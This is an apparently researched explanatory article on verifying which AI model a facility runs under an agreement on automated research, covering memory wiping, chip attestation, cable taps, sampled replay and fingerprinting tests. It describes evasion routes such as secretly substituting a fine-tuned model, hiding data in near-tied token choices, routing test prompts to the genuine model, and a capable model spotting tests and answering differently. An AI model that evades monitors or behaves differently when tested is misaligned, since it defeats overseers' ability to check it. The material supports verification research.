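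This method requires a great deal of extra hashing because some labels are too easy to rebuild. The machine computes those labels only as steps toward harder ones and then overwrites them. Filling 130 GiB (about 140 GB) in one piece would take 9.1 trillion hashes to produce 4.4 billion usable labels, or 61 hours at the measured speed. Amodo cut this work drastically by dividing the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller pattern. The tested processor could compute 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline, so Amodo used patterns in which rebuilding a label takes at least 65,536 hashes.

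The company ran the basic algorithm on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory plus an attached drive. It then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs. Scaling those results to a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system gives an estimated wiping time of 43 minutes, not counting the disks or the challenges. Nobody has yet wiped a GB200 tray this way.

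A prover would need to hash only 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's processor to rebuild missing labels within the millisecond. Amodo regards one millisecond as a generous overestimate of the time a reply needs, and a deadline of 10 microseconds would leave the same processor time for only about 400 hashes. A millisecond is also hundreds of times longer than it takes to fetch data from another server, so timing alone would not stop the prover from keeping M3 on a nearby server. samdorey therefore requires all connected devices to be wiped at the same time. The verifier could instead disconnect the machine from other servers, which Cankaya gives as the alternative to a tight deadline.

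Disks are much slower. Amodo's 1 TB test drive, advertised at 4,000 MB per second, slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second, so filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 system with 15 TB of storage could need more than 24 hours. A monthly wipe of 43 minutes would take up 0.1 percent of the facility's working time, while one lasting a day would take up over 3 percent. Moving storage out of the servers would help, but the verifier would then have to control what those servers load from it.

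Any wipe will leave some memory untouched, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to perform it. Amodo hopes to keep the unwiped memory below 1 GiB. A large model would not fit in that space, but a rank-8 adapter for the 810 GB model would take up only about 0.8 GB, and a prover could split the adapter among several machines. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

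### Whose chips and whose keys

Supporters of attestation point out that much of it already exists. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have all built or announced forms of confidential computing. The UK's AI Security Institute used some existing implementations in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Aarne calls the current technologies a patchwork and proposes extending them to cover an entire data center, with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. He argues that customers and regulators already have reasons to want this, which would help pay for it. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, add that data-center operators could prove that nobody had altered or sabotaged the work they host. Attestation also reports the code and data inside the chip directly, whereas a verifier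 using external sensors has to infer them.

Critics reply that every attestation ultimately relies on a manufacturer's key. If the US government could compel an American chip maker to sign a false report, the Chinese government could not tell it from a true one, and an American verifier would have the same worry about a report from a Huawei chip. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". The objection is much weaker for a domestic regulator, unless the regulated company has some special influence over the chip maker.

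Even an honest manufacturer can ship chips with security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security features. Researchers have also published physical attacks on such enclaves, which are a serious concern when the prover owns the building and has physical access to the hardware. Some flaws are in the silicon or in permanent firmware and cannot be fixed by an update, so the chips may have to be replaced. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

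One modest remedy is to let the verifier, rather than the manufacturer, approve the system software a chip will start. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to do this by revoking the manufacturer's keys, but it would not reveal a weakness built into the chip. The essay *notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests putting GPUs in a data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each GPU together. This would make it much harder to load the wrong model at the start. Both sides would still depend on whoever made the chips, and the plan suits a shared site better than a prover's own facility.

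Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach that uses purpose-built hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could inspect all data going in or out. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys used to sign claims. The design would be open source, and all parties could audit it and monitor the supply chain. Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple are co-authors, so some of the most prominent supporters of attestation also think rival states need something better than the chips now on sale.

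Such hardware will take time to develop. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Nine months after the memo, Petrie and colleagues thought the key components could be ready "in the coming years", and warned that early versions might compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests adding the guarantee processor to future AI chips as a separate small die in the same package, which would not help with chips already installed. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that progress on secure hardware appears to have stalled because the work is expensive and unlikely to bring in much revenue, though a few start-ups are developing tamper protection, some of which would fit existing servers.

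Publishing the chip's design would not be enough either, because each side must also confirm that the finished chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Cankaya is more pessimistic, noting that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He recommends giving this goal very low priority and looking for methods that can be added to existing facilities within weeks or months.

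If the AI chips can't be trusted to report on themselves, separate devices can do the monitoring. These can be much simpler than an AI chip, and each side can build its own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing such devices on every cable into and out of a cluster to record hashes of the traffic, which an auditor can later require the prover to explain.

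## Recomputing a sample of the facility's outputs

To account for a hash of network traffic, the prover has to produce the data behind it and show that a registered model generates the recorded output from the recorded input. The verifier checks the model by its outputs, so it doesn't have to trust the chips that ran the model. Because rerunning everything would take far too much hardware, the verifier reruns a random sample.

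### One request from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's working draft describes a complete system of this kind, which nobody has built yet. Suppose one of the facility's research agents asks M2 to find a bug in a training script. The request reaches M2 and the answer leaves over the same cable, which connects a group of a few hundred AI chips to the rest of the building. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, sends a copy of the light to a network tap. The tap hashes the passing data in groups of packets. It can't identify where M2's answer begins or ends. Cankaya wants to keep it that simple because a device that never interprets the data gives an attacker very little to exploit.

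The verifier's tap sends out only hashes. Another splitter gives the prover and the verifier identical copies of them. The prover keeps a record of the traffic and recomputes each hash from it to make sure the tap isn't sending anything else. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen data, so each side records when the hashes arrive. The prover also writes a manifest, which lists what traffic it claims each stretch of hashes represents and how its machines produced that traffic.

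Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them to the audit environment, a sealed set of computers inside the prover's building. One of these hashes covers the answer about the training script. The prover has to supply the recorded request and answer, the settings, and M2's weights, which the computers can compare with the registered hash tree. The prover can't substitute a more innocent exchange, because it wouldn't match the hash the verifier has held for weeks.

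The audit environment contains at least three small clusters from different supply chains, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reassembles the packets, hashes them, runs M2 on the request and compares the result with the recorded answer. The rerun needs powerful AI chips, which even the cluster's owner may not trust. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple processor gives those chips the request but not the recorded answer, and makes the comparison itself, so the chips can't fake a match.

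If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room. By default, it only repeats the hashes that passed. The prover's equipment converts the verdict from light to an electrical signal and back, and can randomize its timing, which removes messages hidden in the signal. The verifier's cluster gets a copy of the verdict as sent, so the prover can't secretly change it.

The prover fails the check outright if it can't produce data that match the hash. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the prover may have run M3, recorded the wrong settings or had a technical fault. If the clusters disagree with one another, no verdict is released and an investigation begins.

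### Why an honest rerun can differ

Recomputation works only if rerunning the same model on the same input gives the same output, and on ordinary AI servers it often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one input through the same large model 1,000 times. The software always picked the model's top-scoring token (a word or piece of a word), which should have made every output identical, but the runs produced 80 different outputs.

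The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the sum. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number disappears when the computer rounds. But 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. A forward pass contains billions of additions, and the rounding differences slightly shift the scores of the possible next tokens. Usually the model still picks the same token, but when two are nearly tied, it may pick the other one. Every later token can then change, because the model computes each token from the ones before it.

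The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the software uses different calculation routines for different batch sizes. M2's output for the same question may therefore differ slightly between busy and quiet periods. Chip designs also differ in how many products they add at once and how they approximate functions such as exponentials. Software updates can change the order of addition too.

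The verifier can handle rounding differences by recording enough about the original run to reproduce its rounding exactly, or by measuring how much honest runs differ and accepting differences up to that size.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that most of the differences only look random. He ran unmodified, widely used software on rented Nvidia chips and got bit-identical results whenever he held a few conditions fixed. To reproduce an output, the verifier must know the chip model, the exact weights in the format used, how the prover split the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each forward pass. Only the batch size changes while the server runs, so logging it adds one whole number per pass. The text of the other requests in the batch never affected the result.

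Different cards of the same type gave identical results, as did the H100 and the newer H200, which share an arithmetic design, while an A100 and an H100 gave different results. But the verifier doesn't necessarily need the prover's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its results exactly matched those of four kinds of Nvidia chip for individual blocks of the model, and those of the A100 for a full pass through the model. The main exception was very short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes used a proprietary routine that the program couldn't yet imitate. In one such test, 37.9 percent of the values from one operation differed.

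Some routines are unpredictable because they use atomic additions, in which many parts of a chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. No log of settings can reproduce that order. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for compressed weights, and considers it rare in modern software. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives some reason for caution, because four of its 20 repeated runs produced different tokens from the originals on the same input, and the routine responsible has not been identified. A treaty could ban atomic additions in declared facilities, but someone would first have to find every routine that uses them.

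Besides rounding, the log has to record the exact prompt template, the state of any stored intermediate results, the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which lists these items, notes that even a full record doesn't guarantee an exact match. The record does help in tracing a failed match, because it makes known differences visible.

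Another approach is to make the server itself more predictable. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines whose results don't depend on batch size, but they reduce throughput by about 20 percent. DeepSeek reports very little overhead from similar routines in its V4 model. *EigenAI* (2026) claims exact reproducibility with negligible loss of speed for its developers' own service. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batches in advance and reports full agreement in all 1,336 test conditions. Any change of driver, chip arrangement or batch shape then requires new validation, which could be a nuisance in a facility that updates its software often.

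Removing the effect of batch size also removes evidence the verifier could use to detect undeclared requests. If the prover slips such requests into M2's batches, ordinary routines leave a trace of the larger batch in the rounding of the declared answers. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require provers to use routines that preserve this evidence.

He also tested how much of this evidence an approximate comparison across chip types can still detect. When an H100 reran work from an A100, changing how the weights were compressed produced a difference about 27 times the normal difference between the chips. Changing the batch size produced a difference 1.08 times the normal one, which the verifier couldn't distinguish from noise. An approximate comparison may therefore be good enough to identify a model but still miss extra work done on the same chips.

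### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues expect tolerance to remain necessary because real facilities mix chip types and custom software. Their method uses the way many servers choose each token. The model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

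The noise comes from a random seed, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate it exactly. If the verifier's rerun favors token v and the prover reported token c, the method measures the gap between them:

d = (ℓᵥ + T · gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T · g_c)

The gap is zero when the tokens match, as over 98 percent do in honest runs, and small when rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. A token that M2 would almost never generate gives a large gap. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce. Because the verifier already has the whole answer, it can score every token in a single forward pass, which typically processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating the answer did.

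Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that compares internal values. The prover saves a compressed sample of the numbers in M2's later calculations, and the verifier computes the same sample from its rerun. Comparing the two samples reveals small changes even when every token matches.

Both versions were tested on small deviations from the declared setup. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the smallest tested number of tokens that separated these deviations from honest runs almost perfectly, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. The honest runs came from several chip setups.

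| Deviation from the declared setup | Comparing tokens | Comparing internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded from 16 bits to 4 | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 100 tokens | not detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | not detected | not detected |

The paper's headline figures, 300 tokens and 2 tokens for 4-bit weights, use a measure that also covers higher false-alarm rates. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover, it could detect even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens by comparing tokens.

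Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned successor. If M3 were a much better researcher than M2, it would probably differ from M2 more than a 4-bit copy does, but a light fine-tune that changed M2's behavior only on certain research problems might be harder to detect. A mismatch can also have causes other than different weights. In a trial on five companies serving the same open model, two of the companies whose outputs diverged were using an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

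Comparing internal values alone can miss a substitution. M3 could write the answer, and the prover could then run M2 over M3's text and save M2's internal values, which would match the verifier's rerun. The verifier therefore also has to use the seed to check that M2 would have chosen those tokens. The seed has to be fixed before the answer exists. Otherwise the prover could search for a seed that makes M2 give M3's answer, which is easy for a yes-or-no answer but infeasible for a page of text.

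TOPLOC, an earlier method that also compares internal values, has the same weakness. It keeps the largest values from the model's last layer and needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that it caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for small changes, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization. They reached the same accuracy with 25 to 75 percent less data. However, TOPLOC has been tested in conditions closer to real use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model with the help of computers its developers didn't control, used TOPLOC to check those computers' outputs and reports that checking them could be up to 100 times as fast as generating them.

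A dishonest server can exploit the tolerance to send a hidden message by choosing between nearly tied tokens, since each choice looks like ordinary rounding. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied this as a way to steal weights in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. In their design, a company logs every input, output and seed, and a separate server reruns a random subset and flags unlikely tokens. On Qwen3-30B, this cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the unprotected amount. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate behind that result is unclear, because the abstract gives it as under 1 percent and the introduction as 0.01 percent.

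A 200-fold slowdown protects a very large file well, but it does much less to keep M3's research advice from getting out. By the same arithmetic, up to 5 GB a day could still leave the facility, which is roughly 800 million words of plain text. Exact replay therefore seems worth the extra bookkeeping when the parties are rival states. A domestic auditor who mainly wants to know whether M2 is answering could probably accept the tolerance.

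### How many outputs to check

Suppose M3 secretly produced a fraction p of the facility's outputs. One random check misses M3 with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false output is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting P to 95 percent and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If M3 produced 1 percent of the outputs, the verifier needs about 300 checks. For 0.1 percent it needs about 3,000, and for 0.01 percent about 30,000. The total number of outputs doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the number of checks, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion outputs as for a million.

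Recomputing only a sample keeps the amount of computation low. Cankaya considers 3,200 sampled exchanges a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three current server processors. It would occupy about 275 for 32,000 exchanges of 100,000 tokens, which is perhaps closer to the work of research agents. Imitating another chip's rounding multiplies both figures by at least ten, giving roughly 30 and 2,750 processors.

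If a check exposes M3 only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. Statistical methods also have trouble when M3 answers rarely, because M2's answers outweigh M3's when tokens are averaged over many answers. Judging each answer separately avoids this but produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 3,000 checks would raise about 30 false alarms, compared with about three real ones if M3 wrote 0.1 percent of the outputs.

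The share of outputs that M3 produces is also a poor measure of what it contributes. A prover might use M2 for routine coding and ask M3 only which experiments to run, how to change the architecture or why a training run failed. Five hundred good answers to such questions could be worth a great deal to a research program. If the verifier reruns one output in 10,000, as in the earlier example, it has a 4.9 percent chance of catching M3 in those 500 answers. A prover that stands to lose twenty times what it hopes to gain breaks even at 5 percent, just above that chance.

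If M3 keeps answering 500 questions a day, the chance of detection rises to about 50 percent after 14 days and 95 percent after 60. But M3 might have finished its most valuable work in the first week.

The verifier can also concentrate its checks where M3 would be most useful. Suppose the facility handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100,000 come from research agents. If the verifier spreads 3,000 checks across all requests, the chance of detecting M3 reaches 95 percent only after M3 has answered about 100,000 of them. If all 3,000 checks go to the research requests, it reaches 95 percent after about 100. Cankaya's manifest makes this possible because the prover can label the hashes by type of content, and the audit environment can check the labels of the records it opens. The prover could still label M3's research as customer chat, and a random sample would almost certainly miss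 100 false records among 100 million. Targeting therefore works best when the verifier can independently tell which machines the research agents use.

### What a match proves

An exact match shows that M2 produces the recorded output when given the recorded input and settings. Replay is therefore a strong test for substitution, provided that M3 produces enough of the answers for some to appear in the sample. Replay does not test ancestry, because if the prover registers M3 under a false history, M3's outputs will still match exactly. Checking the history would require replaying the training, which *OPEN-1B* (2026) made possible for one open model, with matrix multiplication several times slower than normal.

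Replay also works only if the taps capture everything. Rinberg and colleagues assume a tamper-evident log and no hidden channels, which is reasonable for a company guarding against a compromised server. Under a treaty, the prover owns the servers and would like some traffic to go unrecorded. Cankaya worries most about radio signals and power lines, and thinks holding such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. He expects such a limit to make undeclared AI work impractical. It would make moving a large model very slow, but one kilobit per second is still about 11 MB a day, or nearly two million words of research notes.

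The tapped cables also carry remote logins, file transfers and messages that coordinate the machines. M3's answers could leave in an apparently ordinary file transfer, so the prover would have to explain nearly all outgoing traffic, not only M2's answers. Cankaya lists what this traffic actually consists of as an open question and asks engineers how much of it a facility could realistically account for. A research agent running on the same group of machines as M3 could exchange messages with it that never cross the tapped cables.

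The prover also has to assume that nothing except the verdict leaves the audit environment. The verifier's machines work directly on the weights and on customers' data, and Cankaya thinks that leaking even a few bits could matter. A dishonest cluster could leak one bit by deliberately returning a wrong result, because this would prevent a verdict and the missing verdict would be a signal. He proposes that the parties agree on how many such faults to tolerate. He also wants the audit environment to be shielded more strictly than the main facility, which is more practical for a room of perhaps three server racks than for a whole data center.

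Even with perfect taps and a sealed room, the prover could pass off M3's work as M2's. If M3 generates an answer elsewhere and the prover puts it in M2's prompt with an instruction to repeat it, M2 produces the text and the replay matches. The recorded input would contain M3's answer, but the verifier would have to notice it and ask where it came from.

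## Telling models apart by their answers

Replay requires M2's weights, a complete record of the traffic and a sealed room. A verifier may have none of these and only be able to send prompts and read the replies. Anyone who rents a model over the internet is in the same position, and most methods for identifying a model this way come from efforts to catch companies that sell access to one model but run a cheaper one. They rely on behavioral fingerprints, which are patterns in a model's answers that help identify it.

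A passive fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that nobody put there on purpose. For example, when asked for a random number, language models give some numbers more often than others, and the most common numbers differ from model to model. A planted fingerprint is a fixed phrase that the owner fine-tunes the model to give in reply to a secret, odd string of text. The owner can later test whether an unknown model gives the same phrase. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, also describes TRAP, which needs no such training. It searches for a string that makes one particular model give a chosen answer while other models respond incoherently.

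Planting a fingerprint helps an owner recognize stolen copies, but it is less useful to a treaty verifier because it depends on the cooperation of the owner, who here is the prover. Even if the prover honestly planted a reply in M2, light fine-tuning would probably not remove it, so M3 would give the same reply. A planted fingerprint is therefore better evidence of a model's lineage than of its exact identity.

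### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose the verifier asks M2 to choose red, green or blue 100 times and gets 70 blues, 20 greens and 10 reds. It asks the deployed model the same question 100 times and gets 50 blues, 35 greens and 15 reds. Two sets of 100 answers from M2 would also differ, because the software picks each word partly at random. The verifier therefore needs to know whether the difference between M2's answers and the deployed model's is larger than chance would explain.

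If both sets came from one model, the best estimate of its habits would be the average of the two, or 60 blues, 27.5 greens and 12.5 reds per hundred. A standard measure of how far the sets stray from that estimate is chi-squared:

X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The distance, summed over all six counts, is 8.4. When one model produces both sets, a distance at least that large occurs about 1.5 percent of the time. A verifier who accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise an alarm, while one who insists on 1 percent would collect more answers.

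*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that asks five such questions 50 times each. The audit combines the five results so that the strongest one dominates. If a dishonest operator recognizes some of the questions and sends them to the right model, the others can still expose the swap. An audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced in the paper.

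The test is reliable only if its reference answers come from the claimed model. Miao and colleagues collected most of theirs from the developers' official services, which makes sense for catching a reseller. Under an agreement, however, the prover also runs the official service, so the verifier would want reference answers generated with weights that match M2's registered hash, perhaps in a single run in the sealed audit environment. The verifier could reuse those answers for as long as M2 and its settings stayed the same.

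Longer answers carry more information, but they almost never repeat word for word, so counting them doesn't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured instead how similar the answers are. Their most effective version counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and computes

D = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

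Suppose a reference set contains "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and a deployed set contains "a cat sat" and "a cat slept". The two answers within each set match in two word positions. Across the sets, the four pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The distance is 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.25) = 1.5.

To find the distance expected by chance, the verifier can shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and compute D again. The two other ways of dividing these four answers give 0 and −1.5, so the real division gives the largest distance, but four answers are too few for that to mean much. With hundreds of answers and a thousand shuffles, the verifier can see how rarely chance produces a distance as large as the real one. If the verifier can draw many reference answers, it can also compare M2 with itself a thousand times, as Gao and colleagues did in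 their main experiments.

They asked each model to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages for up to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten answers per snippet. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 percent against compressed or watermarked copies of five open models.

### Audits of companies that sell access

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the network addresses through which nine companies were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. The test accepted either of two common number formats as genuine, and each audit cost at most a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states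 that Together saw none of the work before publication.

A failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. The company may have compressed the weights, added a watermark or mishandled a sampling setting. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Yet the answers from one company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

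*One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested 165 models with questions that call for a single-token answer, and found a proprietary model whose answers it couldn't distinguish from those of a freely available Qwen model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test, among others, on "shadow" services, which resell model access unofficially. At one of these services, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed from those of the official models. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts it samples.

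### How many prompts would expose M3

If the prover replaced M2 with an unrelated model, a few hundred short questions would very probably be enough to detect it. Miao and colleagues tested all 240 pairings of 16 current models, with one model secretly answering every request meant for another. In nearly every pairing, 250 requests gave strong average evidence of the swap. When they varied the number of requests for four of the models, as few as 50 gave the right verdict over 90 percent of the time.

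A compressed copy of M2 is harder to tell from the original. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open models, but the classifiers distinguished the originals from their 8-bit copies no better than chance. When they applied Gao and colleagues' test to smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent. Gao and colleagues had found 8-bit copies much easier to detect, so the number of prompts needed seems to depend heavily on the model and the setup. Missing such a copy does little harm to an agreement on automated research, because a compressed M2 can be treated as M2 for most purposes. An 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B scored 77.8 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 78.2 percent for the original.

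M3 matters most because it may be better at research than M2, and that possibility is the reason for the limit. It is also the hardest to recognize, since it starts from M2's weights and keeps most of M2's behavior. A few days of training on research problems might not change how it answers a question like "What is your favorite color?"

Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many answers. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier could name the source of a single answer 81 percent of the time when choosing among eight models from different families, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. With two sizes of the same Llama model, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If its errors were independent,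 a majority vote over about 50 answers would raise its accuracy from 61 to 95 percent. If it were right only 51 percent of the time on single answers, reaching 95 percent would take about 6,800 answers.

Modarres and colleagues also made a series of near-identical models by adding an adapter to a base model and increasing the adapter's strength in steps. The versions with the strongest adapters were fairly easy to tell from the base, but accuracy in telling neighboring versions of Llama apart stayed close to chance. That is worrying if a developer updates its model in many small steps. Their classifier was also trained on sample answers from both models. A verifier has no sample answers from M3, but a two-sample test needs them only from M2.

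Experiments on fine-tuning itself gave more encouraging results. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, and after 42 training steps their test detected the change more than half the time. This was true even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia snippets, which shows that training on one subject had changed the model's answers on another.

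Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to magnify such shifts. They look for prompts on which the model's two top tokens are almost exactly tied. If the tokens' scores differ by δ and the temperature is T, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

Suppose fine-tuning turns an exact tie between two answers into a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, P, the probability of the favored answer, rises from 50 percent to 50.2 percent, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, P rises to 99.995 percent, so a model that used to give each answer about half the time now almost always gives the same one.

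The test asks five such questions three times each. If M2 splits evenly on every question, it will give three identical answers to each of the five only about once in 1,000 audits, so constant answers across all five are a strong sign of change. On nine open models with up to 9 billion weights, the test used these 15 short answers to detect even a single step of fine-tuning fairly well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on models hundreds of times larger. The method found usable prompts on about three-quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints searched. The ties seem to come partly from irregular rounding on busy servers, so a facility that made its servers fully reproducible for replay might have fewer ties.

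However, the same sensitivity picks up harmless changes. A new driver, a different chip or an edited system prompt can break a tie as easily as fine-tuning can. Chauvin and colleagues designed their method to react to any change, and the verifier can't learn from it which kind of change occurred.

### The price of tolerance

A test that ignores harmless changes has the opposite problem. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, wanted an audit that would pass honest companies whatever temperature, sampling rules or default instructions they used. Their method scores each answer by how surprising the claimed model finds it. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the score is

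z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces a few very surprising answers. The method therefore adjusts the assumed temperature until the average score is zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Scoring requires the claimed model's weights, so for M2 it would have to happen inside the sealed room, though the prompts could come from outside.

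Mei and colleagues simulated a company that secretly sent one in ten requests to a different model. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect the switch when the company claimed to be running Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
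| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release is the closest stand-in for M2 and M3 in these experiments, and it is the one the audit had difficulty detecting. The last two rows concern the same model served in two places, so the settings could determine whether the audit detected it. On long answers from the developer's platform, the detection rate never rose above 7 percent, even when the older model answered a quarter of the requests. But the audit raised an alarm 79 to 99 percent of the time at an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

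Earlier methods did worse. When Mei and colleagues adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range of settings, it caught none of the one-in-ten substitutions they tried. Cai and colleagues had already found that when a compressed copy supplied only 20 percent of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, no more often than for an honest company. The square-root rule explains much of this. If M3 writes a tenth of the answers, the difference between the pooled sets shrinks to about a tenth of its full size, and the verifier needs roughly 100 times as many prompts. As in replay, judging each answer separately avoids some of that increase.

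Unlike a customer, a verifier under an agreement can insist on knowing the settings. If the prover must register the temperature, the standing instructions and the software version along with the weights, the test has to tolerate much less legitimate variation and can be far more sensitive. The agreement could also require the prover to return log probabilities, the model's own scores for the tokens it chose. Cai and colleagues found these a much stronger signal than text, but many companies withhold them. Even then, the verifier should follow an alarm with an exact replay before making any accusation.

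### Which model receives the prompts

As with attestation, the prover could show inspectors the real M2 while its research agents use M3. Test prompts are useful only if they enter through the same interface as the agents' requests and look the same to the software that assigns requests to machines.

Test questions also have to look like ordinary work. Few researchers ask for a random color 50 times in a row, and Cai and colleagues describe how a company could detect familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The audit papers mostly address operators who filter prompts this way. A capable M3 might also recognize a test without the operator's help and answer differently, but the papers' experiments don't cover this. Mei and colleagues' method is harder to spot because it uses natural prompts, each only once.

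The verifier could avoid test prompts altogether and study the text that the agents produce in the course of their work, but Modarres and colleagues' results suggest that this may be unreliable for some tasks. Their classifier's accuracy with eight models was above 84 percent on explanations, advice and creative writing, but fell to 36 percent on rewriting tasks, where the prompt largely dictates the answer. Much of a research agent's work, such as fixing a bug or reformatting a table, leaves the model just as little choice in what it writes. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents LIDAR, a method for identifying the model inside a coding agent and for recognizing when it is none of the registered ones. According to the paper, similar behavior doesn't establish that two models have the same weights.

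Because a prover can imitate or remove a fingerprint, a match is weak evidence that the model is the declared one if the prover is determined to cheat. A mismatch under agreed settings still gives the verifier good reason to demand an explanation. Researchers have not settled how well such tests work against a prover who adapts to them, and *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), the program of the May meeting, lists the question as a research topic.

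Fingerprints can expose substitution if the prompts reach M3. Comparing M3's answers with its own reference set can't expose a false claim about its ancestry, and neither can replay. Fingerprints also can't detect a hidden model, because it never receives the prompts.

The method looks most promising for an evaluator the company has invited in. An evaluator with an employee's access could check Anthropic's 14-day restriction by sending a few short questions each day through the interface that the capability-research agents use, and watching for the day the answers change. Chauvin and colleagues did something similar from outside, monitoring 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a company's public notice that it had replaced the model.

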